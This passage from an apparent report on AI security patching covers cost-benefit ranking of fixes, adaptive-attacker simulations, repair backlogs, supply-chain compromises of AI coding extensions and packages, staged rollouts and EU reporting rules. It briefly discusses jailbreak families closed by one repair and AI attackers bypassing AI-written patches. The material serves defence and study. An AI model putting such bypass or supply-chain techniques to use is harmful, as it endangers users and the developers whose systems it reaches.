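Setting a budget before seeing what different budgets would achieve can be wasteful. Emmerich and colleagues calculate the whole trade-off between cost and the NetShield score. They set a limit on total cost, use a solver to find the set to patch with the highest score within that limit, then raise the limit by one unit and repeat.

The resulting curves vary widely. In a network of contacts among 190 people at a conference, each extra unit of spending had less effect than the one before. In an artificial network with a few large hubs, the curve had sudden jumps, where a slightly larger budget made it possible to choose one hub instead of several smaller points. In the earlier comparison of one hub with six smaller points, one more unit of budget produced a 49 per cent larger drop in the spectral radius. A manager who sees such a jump just above the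 current budget has a good case for asking for one more unit.

The solver optimizes the score exactly, but the score is an approximation. On a network of 27 cities, search methods that used the spectral radius directly found better solutions on parts of the curve because the score was inaccurate there.

### Ranking patches inside one organisation

A company that deploys AI knows more about its own systems than any coordinator, so it can use more detailed methods. *VulRG* (Jiang, Oo and colleagues, 2025) uses two graphs of a company's system. One shows which machines communicate, and so which routes an attacker could take to important machines. The other shows which components depend on each other, and so how damage spreads after an exploit. The method combines the graphs into a risk score for the whole system, then chooses the patch that lowers the score most.

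That rule has no cost in it. The same research group added one in a later simulation. Jiang, Oo and colleagues (2025), in *CyGATE*, calculate

risk-to-cost ratio = business value × share of value lost × chance of exploitation ÷ patch cost

For example, if a retailer's order database is worth 500,000 and there is a 10 per cent chance of a successful exploit that would destroy 40 per cent of that value, the expected loss is 20,000. A patch that costs 4,000 then has a ratio of expected loss to cost of 5. This is nearly the formula at the start of this section, applied to a single company that will certainly install the patch. A plugin's maintainer would also need to include transfer and uptake for every customer.

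Vorobeychik and Pritchard account for how an attacker would combine flaws, using an approach they call plan interdiction. The defender chooses a set of fixes, and the attacker then plans the best attack that is still possible. The defender looks for the set that gives the best result after that attack, minus the cost of the fixes.

In their simulation, the attacker tried to reach one sensitive file, sometimes with stolen passwords or a flaw nobody else knew about. Together, the machines had 104 known vulnerabilities, 81 of which came from the standard Windows desktop set-up. The researchers repeatedly added the patch that lowered the risk most, aiming to cut the chance of a successful attack to 5 per cent. Patching fewer than ten of the 104 lowered the risk dramatically. Most of the patches chosen first fixed flaws that were likely to be exploitable on any given desktop.

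This is encouraging for anyone who maintains shared components, since a flaw common to many machines is especially worth fixing early. But the simulation gave every patch the same cost. Patching every desktop may cost far more than patching a single server, so the same ten patches might not be the best use of the money. The method also adds patches one at a time, so it can miss pairs that work only when applied together.

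### Testing a rule on past attacks

One way to compare two patching rules is to count how many of last year's attacks each would have stopped. This assumes that attackers would have behaved the same way after the patches.

Suppose a company recorded 100 successful attacks. Sixty used flaw X and ten used flaw Y, both of which lead to the customer database. The other 30 used flaw Z, which leads to a separate test server. The company can patch only two of the flaws.

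| Patches | Attacks stopped in the replay | Attacks stopped if X's attackers all switch to Y |
|---|---|---|
| X and Z | 90 | 30 |
| X and Y | 70 | 70 |

Replaying the attack record favours patching X and Z. But if the attackers who used X can use Y instead, patching X and Z leaves the database as exposed as before. It becomes the worse choice once more than a third of them switch, and a smaller share is enough if the database matters more than the test server. The attack record can't show what share would switch, because nobody had patched X at the time.

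Simulating attackers who adapt avoids this mistake but introduces its own assumptions. *VulnGym* (Della Penna, Parracino and colleagues, 2026) trains an attacker by trial and error against a defender who follows a chosen patching rule with a limited budget. The simulated network contains real vulnerabilities, which appear on the dates they became public. It bases its attackers on profiles of two real hacking groups.

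Rules that accounted for each machine's importance did better in these tests than rules based on severity scores, which had clear shortcomings. Della Penna and colleagues also found that the right rule depended on the attacker and the network's layout, so no fixed order suits everyone. Their attacker can install a way to stay on a machine after the defender patches it. The benefit formula should therefore count a patch as protection only for products that attackers haven't already entered, since the others need cleaning as well as patching.

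The *CyGATE* simulation also has an adaptive attacker, who guesses which flaws the defender has patched and changes targets. *CyGATE* reports better protection than ranking by CVSS alone. But the defender ranks flaws using the same exploitation estimates that drive the simulated attacks, an advantage a real defender wouldn't have.

### One patch for a family of attacks

An attacker may only need to change a blocked exploit slightly to make it work again. In that case, the benefit of a fix depends on how many related attacks it covers. The benefit, b, of a filter that recognises only one jailbreak may be close to zero a week later.

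Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, work out how much wider coverage helps. They group attacks into patch regions, families that a single repair can close. Suppose there are 100 possible attacks, and each round of testing finds one at random. If every repair closes only the attack found, the expected number of rounds until all are closed is

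100 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100) ≈ 519

Most of that time goes on waiting for the last few, as testing keeps finding attacks that are already closed. If the attacks form ten equal families and each repair closes a whole family, the expected number is

10 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10) ≈ 29

In this example, a repair that covers a whole family could cost almost 18 times as much per round as a narrow one and still be worth it. The gain from broad repairs is smaller when one family is hard to find. If testers find it only once in 1,000 rounds on average, the work takes about 1,000 rounds however good the repairs are.

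The result also assumes that each repair closes the whole family and that later updates don't undo it. Research on automated repair of ordinary software gives reason to doubt this. *P2Patch* (2026) had an AI system attack patches for 101 known vulnerabilities after the repair process had accepted them, and the system got past the patch in 41 per cent of runs. If repairs failed that often in the example, the 29 rounds would become about 50, as long as failed repairs did no damage. Using each successful bypass to improve the patch raised the share of attacks blocked in separate tests, but not to 100 per cent.

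A persistent attacker can do better still. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), an AI attacker could read each code change an AI defender made, and it won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed something. Rounds in the same session built on one another, so this isn't a failure rate for patches in general. But it does mean that blocking the original exploit isn't enough to justify setting b to 1.

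### Making an attack not worth the effort

The second half of Majumdar and Chavan's paper describes a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. The defender decides how much to spend on finding flaws early and how much on repairing the system quickly after a compromise. The attacker sees these choices and decides how hard to look for a flaw.

Let d be the rate at which the defender finds and removes flaws, and s the rate at which the defender repairs a compromised system. If the attacker responds in the most profitable way, then

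chance of compromise = 1 − √(d × s / θ)

where θ is higher when a successful attack is worth more and lower when searching costs the attacker more. Once d × s reaches θ, the chance is zero, because the attacker can't expect to make a profit and doesn't try.

Quick repair therefore discourages attacks as well as shortening them. The researchers calculated the defender's best choice for several sets of invented costs:

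| What the defender pays for | Chance of compromise | Average time compromised |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 50% | 0.50 |
| Finding flaws earlier | 33% | 0.33 |
| Repairing faster | 36% | 0.22 |
| Both | 33% | 0.20 |
| Enough to deter the attacker | 0% | 0 |

The time is in arbitrary units and is averaged over all cases, including those without a compromise. The second and third rows show that faster repair leaves slightly more compromises but much less time under an attacker's control. As with the late cure for infected agents, this is better only if the harm builds up over time.

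The two kinds of spending also partly replace each other. With the paper's standard figures, a small improvement in finding flaws saves 2 units of loss per unit of improvement, but only 1.4 if repair is twice as fast (own arithmetic). Enough spending always deters the attacker in this model, but accepting some successful attacks may be cheaper for the defender.

The game has only one vulnerability, so it can't be used to choose between patching a base model and a plugin, and the attacker can't switch to another target. It also leaves out the patch regions. It is useful as a reminder that a company with a slow patch may gain more from better monitoring and recovery than from another month of work on the patch.

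### When the estimates are only ranges

Few teams will have a single reliable number for any input, but they can still make a reasonable choice from low and high estimates. The steps below reuse the budget example, with the harm H of each base-model compromise between 1 and 4 and uptake u of the plugin and connector patches between 50 and 100 per cent.

1. **List the possible fixes for each flaw.** Mark the fixes that replace each other, such as the filter and the retraining, and join those that need each other into one item.

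2. **Find the sets that the budget can cover.** Discard any set that is never the best, whatever the true values are. Here only two remain, retraining alone or the four cheaper fixes together.

3. **Find the point at which the choice changes.** Retraining is better when H > 3u. Both sets should be calculated with the same values of H and u, because a higher H raises the benefit of the filter as well.

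4. **Measure the input that could settle the matter.** With uptake between 50 and 100 per cent, the changeover happens at an H between 1.5 and 3. If someone finds that H is below 1.5 or above 3, the choice is clear without knowing uptake. Measuring uptake alone can never settle it, since H could still be on either side. The team should therefore look first at what the base-model products do and whose data they hold.

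5. **If there is no time to measure, compare the worst mistakes.** Choosing the four cheaper fixes costs most if H is 4 and uptake is 50 per cent, when retraining would have averted 20 units more. Choosing retraining costs most if H is 1 and uptake is full, when the other four would have averted 16 more. This slightly favours retraining.

6. **Check what happens if costs overrun.** Retraining takes the entire budget, and an unfinished retraining protects nobody. The four cheaper fixes could cost 25 per cent more than planned and still be affordable, and each one helps as soon as it is installed. A real risk of overrun is enough to outweigh the narrow result of the previous step.

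7. **Repeat the comparison with attackers who switch.** With H at 1 and full uptake, the four cheaper fixes avert 36 compromises and retraining averts 20. Even if retraining drove no attackers elsewhere, the four would stay ahead until more than 44 per cent of the attacks they stopped succeeded by another route.

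## How fast should a fix be sent out, and to whom first?

Releasing a fix quickly gives attackers less time to use the flaw, but it also leaves less time to notice that the new release breaks something or that an attacker wrote it. The right speed depends on how soon attackers start using the flaw, how long users take to install the fix, and how likely the release itself is to be bad.

### Days to exploit, weeks to install

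Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, studied 138 flaws that attackers first exploited in 2023. For 97 of them, attacks began before a patch existed, so no delivery plan could have prevented the first attacks. Mandiant's average time to exploit fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five days in 2023. The sample includes only exploited flaws, and attackers never exploit most flaws. Five days is therefore a reasonable planning figure for a flaw that attackers are likely to exploit, but not for every flaw on the list.

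Users are slower to install fixes. Verizon's 2025 *Data Breach Investigations Report* tracked flaws in devices at the edge of company networks, such as VPN gateways. Organisations fully fixed about 54 per cent of them, and the median fix took 32 days. Both companies sell security services and were measuring ordinary software before 2026, so their figures are only a rough guide to AI plugins. Users of MCP servers also have to wait for a patch to become available, which took an average of 37.3 days for the repaired flaws in Shi and colleagues' study.

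If an exploit appears five days after the patch and a company installs the patch on day 32, the company is exposed for 27 days. Installing twice as fast cuts the exposure to 11 days. If attackers instead produce the exploit twice as fast, the exposure rises only to 29.5 days. When installation is this slow, defenders gain far more by installing faster than attackers gain by working faster.

### When flaws arrive faster than repairs

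The number of flaws to patch is also growing. FIRST, the association behind CVSS and EPSS, forecast about 59,000 new CVE numbers for 2026, compared with about 48,000 in 2025. The totals don't show how many of the flaws AI tools found, and some of the growth comes from more organisations issuing numbers. But Dong and colleagues' tool found more than 20 previously unknown flaws in AI infrastructure, so AI tools probably account for some of the growth.

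Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, models what a faster flow of findings does to an organisation with limited repair capacity. Each system has a pool of U undiscovered flaws, which grows as developers change the code. Findings that need a repair arrive at the rate

arrivals = θ × k × λ × U

where λ is the rate at which people would find each flaw without AI, k is how many times faster AI makes discovery, and θ is the share of findings worth acting on. The backlog grows by the number of arrivals minus the number of repairs, and the team can't make more repairs than its capacity allows. If arrivals exceed capacity on average over the long run, the backlog never stops growing.

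In an invented system with 100 undiscovered flaws, developers add two flaws a week, people find 2 per cent of those still undiscovered each week, and the team can repair four a week. If discovery becomes eight times faster, people find about 16 flaws a week at first. The backlog of found but unrepaired flaws peaks at about 51 after 12 weeks, and the team doesn't clear it until week 44. With twice the repair capacity, the backlog peaks at about 18 and is gone by week 13 (own arithmetic from the model's equations, assuming that every finding needs a repair).

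The surge ends because the pool shrinks to about 12 flaws. Arrivals then fall back to two a week, since nobody can keep finding flaws faster than developers add them. In this model, better discovery alone causes a temporary overload. The overload would be permanent only if developers kept adding flaws faster than the team could repair them, which could happen if AI also speeds up the writing of careless code.

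A backlog does harm in three ways in the model:

- **Worse sorting.** When more findings arrive than the team can assess, dangerous flaws wait behind trivial ones. With a typical sensitivity setting of 1 (an invented value), three times too many findings would triple the exposure from each flaw.
- **Longer exposure.** Flaws wait longer for repair, while attackers may use AI to write exploits sooner.
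- **Easier spread.** A compromised neighbour is more likely to infect a system that has unrepaired flaws. With B of them, the system's susceptibility is 1 − e^(−0.55B), which is 42 per cent for one flaw and 81 per cent for three.

The last of these connects the queue to the spectral threshold, because a growing backlog can push a network over it.

Faghani simulated 260 systems over 70 time steps. In the most detailed test, the network had a few large hubs and discovery was eight times faster than normal. The test compared segmentation, which here means weakening every link between systems by 60 per cent, with doubling repair capacity. Risk in the table is the compromised share of the network, weighted by each system's importance and averaged over 32 runs.

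| Defence | Backlog per system | Risk | Steps until a fifth of the network is compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled repair | 0.330 | 0.657 | 2.4 |
| Segmentation | 0.883 | 0.828 | 1.8 |
| Both | 0.343 | 0.623 | 2.4 |

These results contradict the paper's abstract, which claims that segmentation can reduce the spread more than faster repair in networks with large hubs. Doubled repair did much better in those networks. Adding segmentation to doubled repair lowered risk by only another 5 per cent, whereas adding doubled repair to segmentation lowered it by 25 per cent.

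The susceptibility formula suggests why. At the average backlogs in the table, doubling repair makes a system about 57 per cent less susceptible to its neighbours, which is nearly as good as weakening every link by 60 per cent. Doubling repair also reduces the number of flaws attackers can use directly, whereas segmentation does not.

The data are synthetic, and Faghani presents them as a check on how the model behaves rather than a measurement of real networks. The simulated attack is extreme, with a fifth of the network compromised within three steps whatever the defence. The simulation doesn't include the cost of the two defences, so it can't show which is better value. It does support the claim that slow repair can make contagion worse, even when systems have on average less than one flaw awaiting repair.

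### When the update is the attack

Letting products update themselves is the easiest way to speed up installation, but automatic updates install anything sent through the publisher's channel, including an attacker's code.

On 29 October 2026, users of Cursor, an AI code editor, received a tampered version of the extension that adds Anthropic's Claude Code agent. Business Standard's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension* (2026) reports that the tampered version was in Cursor's own marketplace from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, just over 11 hours. The extension collected information about each machine and tried to give the attacker lasting remote access. Cursor said a key step would have failed on most machines because it needed administrator rights.

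A careful user would have had nothing to spot, since the listing and the publisher's name were genuine. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) first reported that Open VSX, a separate public marketplace, had also carried the tampered version, then added that Ax Sharma of the security company Manifold disputed this. Cursor's later account supports Sharma. According to TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato*, neither Open VSX nor Anthropic's real extension was compromised.

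Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* traces the attack to an access key that Cursor had issued to a supplier, Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies. The key gave access to old coding sessions, some of which contained further credentials. The attackers used those to reach more of Cursor's internal tools, and eventually used a stolen credential to put the tampered build in the marketplace's cache. Cursor revoked the Fireworks key, but TecnoAndroid reports that the attackers already had a credential that could publish extensions. Revoking a stolen key is not enough unless someone also replaces the credentials it could have exposed.

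Withdrawing the extension didn't end the work either, because uninstalling it could leave the attacker's scripts running. Help Net Security reports that Cursor advises companies to isolate affected machines, consider rebuilding them, and replace every credential those machines could reach. Such a cleanup can take much longer than the few minutes needed to install a good update.

LiteLLM, the gateway library, was attacked in a similar way in March 2026. According to the project, someone published two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI, the main registry of Python packages, and PyPI blocked them the same day. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official container image were not affected, because the image pins its dependencies and so didn't fetch the new versions.

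Attackers may be able to publish such an update without breaking into anything, by using a developer's leaked publishing token. The Hacker News' *Over 100 VS Code Extensions Exposed Developers to Hidden Supply Chain Risks* (2025) reports that the security company Wiz found tokens that developers had accidentally left inside their extensions. By Wiz's count, anyone who found them could have sent malware to 150,000 installations. Microsoft revoked the tokens for its marketplace and said it would block extensions that contain working credentials.

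### Pins that don't hold

Pinning should protect a company from surprise updates, but Plugin4Shell showed that an agent may never check that it received the pinned version. Even a pin that works as designed can leave most of the code open to change.

Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* reports that an MCP server pinned to one release ran with 15 different sets of dependencies in five weeks, although nobody had changed its configuration. James Lagermann of Corelight, a network-security company, found this in the company's lab. Of the server's 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the ones that handle encryption and login tokens. The pin covered only the server's own package, and the launcher fetched fresh copies of the dependencies whenever it rebuilt the environment.

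Anyone who waits a day before installing new versions could therefore still be installing new versions of other people's packages every couple of days without knowing it. The servers on that workstation made more than 1,600 connections in a week to management systems such as the firewall, so a malicious package would have had valuable access. Corelight reviewed 35 MCP servers and found that the recommended installation for 23 of them would fetch dependencies from a public registry at each launch, installation or build. The 35 came from two vendors' catalogues and Corelight's lab, so the proportion may differ elsewhere.

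Corelight then froze five servers by installing each one once from a list that specified the exact contents of every package. Nothing changed over two weeks and 457 launches. But freezing also blocks fixes. When the team froze one community server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day. Lagermann checks the servers he maintains for known flaws every night and updates any affected one the next morning. A small company with no one to do this may be safer with automatic updates after a short delay.

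Some changes don't involve an update. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) examined all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 with more than one published version, 51.1 per cent had changed what they advertised, and 40.6 per cent had changed their description or destination while keeping the same identifiers.

Much of this is harmless. Rewritten descriptions affected 3,242 servers, and some may only have improved the wording. The 370 servers that moved to a different host under the same name deserve more attention, because users' requests, and any credentials sent with them, now go to the new host. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine and doesn't claim that any were malicious, but neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

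Servers with silent changes also had about three times the odds of a serious security warning from Kraishan's scanner. Careless maintenance could explain both, so the changes may not cause the weaknesses, but checking for them could still give a registry an easy way to help decide which servers to inspect first. The registry doesn't record versions of the tool definitions, which describe to a model what a server can do, so it could miss the changes that matter most.

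When a server runs on someone else's machine, users can't keep the old version while they review the new one. They can only have their software remember the host and ask for approval if it changes. Kraishan recommends this, and also wants registries to treat a change of host as a breaking release that requires users to consent again.

### Should you wait a day?

Waiting a day gives other people a chance to catch a malicious release, but leaves the known flaw open for another day. Let m be the chance that a new release is malicious, c the share of malicious releases that someone catches within a day, and e the chance that attackers exploit the known flaw in this product during that day. If both kinds of compromise do equal harm, waiting is better when

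c × m > e

The table uses c = 0.9 and two invented cases.

| Release | Risk avoided by waiting | Risk added by waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009 | 0.0001 | Wait |
| Fix for a flaw under attack | 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009 | 0.05 | Install now |

Delaying the routine release avoids nine times as much risk as it adds, but delaying the fix for the flaw under attack adds about 56 times as much risk as it avoids. Neither conclusion depends on exact numbers. Delaying the routine release would still be the better choice unless people caught fewer than 10 per cent of malicious releases on the first day. Delaying the fix for the flaw under attack would be justified only if a malicious release did more than 56 times as much harm as that flaw.

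The two choices are equally good when e is 0.0009 a day, or about 2.7 per cent over 30 days. EPSS scores also cover 30 days, but they aren't for one particular product, so a score of 3 per cent doesn't by itself justify skipping the wait.

If people catch 90 per cent of the remaining malicious releases on the second day, waiting that extra day avoids a risk of 0.00009 but adds one of 0.0001. Waiting one day is therefore slightly better than waiting two, even for the routine release.

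The 90 per cent figure is a guess. A one-day wait would have avoided both the Cursor extension and the LiteLLM releases, but people noticed those attacks quickly. The Hacker News' *Open VSX Removes 77 Malicious Evil Twin Extensions Exfiltrating Developer Data* (2026) describes fake extensions that were uploaded between 26 July and 1 August 2026 and gone by 3 August, so some may have been available for a week. These were new listings that imitated real ones, so checking the publisher's account would have been more useful than waiting.

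If people discover malicious releases mainly by installing them and being harmed, having every user wait a day to install only delays the discovery by a day. Waiting helps if scanners or researchers inspect new releases in the meantime, or if some people install them on test machines with no real data. A registry is well placed to run these checks for everyone because it has each release before its users do.

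A blanket waiting period also needs an exception for urgent repairs, but attackers can exploit that exception by calling a malicious release urgent. Before using the exception, a company should confirm the fix outside the release notes, for example in the CVE record or with the maintainer. If that takes too long, the company can switch the plugin off until it has an answer. Switching it off brings e close to zero, but the company has to go a day without the plugin.

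### Who gets it first

A maintainer can use a staged rollout instead of sending a fix to everyone at once. A few products get the fix first, then more, then all of them, with a pause at each stage to check for problems.

Suppose 1,000 products need a fix, and 10 get it today, 100 tomorrow and the other 890 the day after. If the first group exposes 90 per cent of malicious releases within a day, then with the invented figures above, staging prevents an average of 0.89 compromises by stopping those releases before they reach the other 990 products. For a routine flaw, the delay causes an average of 0.19 compromises, so staging is worthwhile. For a flaw under attack, the delay causes about 92, so everyone should get the fix at once.

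Releasing an update in stages protects better against mistakes than against attackers. An update that crashes a product will crash it for the first ten users, but malicious code can stay inactive until it has reached everyone. An attacker who has stolen publishing credentials may also skip the stages. In Cursor's case, the attacker put the build straight into the marketplace's cache, so a staged rollout by Anthropic would have made no difference. A delay built into the editor could have helped, because the attacker didn't control the editor.

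The two dangers also call for opposite release orders. If the release may be bad, it is better to try it first on products where a failure would do little harm. If attackers are using the flaw, the fix should go first to the products with the highest expected harm per day, counting both the chance of exploitation and the harm it would do. For the plugin in the earlier eight-point example, that means the coding helper, which accounts for 24 of the 29 units of reach. Where compromise can spread, well-connected products should also get the fix earlier.

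A sensible compromise for an urgent fix is to run it on test machines for an hour or two, then send it to the most exposed products, and then to everyone else. There is less to decide with a hosted model, because the provider can protect its riskiest customers first without asking them to install anything.

### Telling some people early

Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. A maintainer can reduce this risk by privately warning the owners of the products with the greatest reach, so they are ready when the fix becomes public. But each person who knows about the flaw might leak it.

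In an invented example, a flaw could cause 100 units of harm, with five companies accounting for 60 units and 50 companies for 80. Each company given early notice has a 1 per cent chance of leaking the news. If none of them leaks it, they escape harm and the other companies don't. If any of them does, nobody is ready and all 100 units of harm occur.

| Companies told early | Chance of a leak | Expected harm |
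|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100 |
| 5 | 5% | 43 |
| 50 | 39% | 52 |

Telling five companies about a fix early is better than telling 50, because the other 45 add more risk of a leak than protection. The best number depends on how much of the use comes from a few customers. If a base model has a few very large customers, giving early notice to a short list may prevent most of the harm. Early notice achieves little for a plugin with thousands of small users, so the maintainer might as well publish the fix as soon as it is ready.

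Early notice also favours large companies, though a small clinic may have more sensitive data than a big retailer. Weighting products by harm as well as size helps correct this, as does warning the companies that host or install software for many small organisations, because they can protect all of them at once.

Suppliers that have been breached must also decide when to warn their customers. Инк, a Russian business publication, reports that attackers got into Fireworks' development systems on 24 October and that Fireworks noticed suspicious activity the same day. The tampered extension appeared five days later, and Fireworks made a public statement on 9 November. A customer who learns of such a breach on the first day can start replacing credentials before anyone uses them to publish something. Because there is no patch to protect, the supplier has much less reason to limit the warning to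 a short list.

### The slowest fifth

An average installation time does not show how long the slowest organisations take. Suppose 80 of 100 companies install a fix after seven days and the other 20 after 60 days. The fast companies are exposed for a total of 560 company-days and the slow ones for 1,200, or 68 per cent of all exposure. Halving the slow companies' delay would save 600 company-days, more than the 560 saved if every fast company installed the fix immediately.

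Companies that are slow to install a fix often have reasons. A hospital may need to test every change, and a bank may allow changes only on certain nights. A maintainer can help by releasing the fix without new features, which would also need testing, and by fixing the older version that these customers still run. A mitigation that needs no new software, such as removing a permission, can protect them in the meantime. Coordinators can also withhold the technical details of an exploit for a few weeks after the fix comes out, although skilled attackers may work them out from the fix.

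### What EU law now requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU, sets deadlines for reporting exploited flaws. Its reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, including to products already on the market. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or mitigation becoming available. The reports go to a national incident-response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also tell affected users and, where necessary, explain how they can protect themselves.

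A flaw that nobody has exploited doesn't trigger these duties, however many products contain it. The duties also apply to severe incidents, which under the Act include those that put malicious code on users' systems, so an attack like the one on Cursor's marketplace would appear to qualify.

The reports are themselves a leak risk, since they may describe flaws that have no patch yet. The Act therefore lets the team that receives a report delay sharing it with other countries in exceptional cases. The Act also does not cover the whole AI supply chain. It generally excludes volunteers who publish a plugin without any commercial activity, as well as many purely hosted services, unless those services are part of a product that the Act covers.

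Most of the Act's other requirements start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to provide security updates separately from new features when technically feasible, which should make it easier for hospitals and banks to install fixes quickly. When automatic security updates are appropriate, they must be on by default, but users must be able to postpone them temporarily or opt out.
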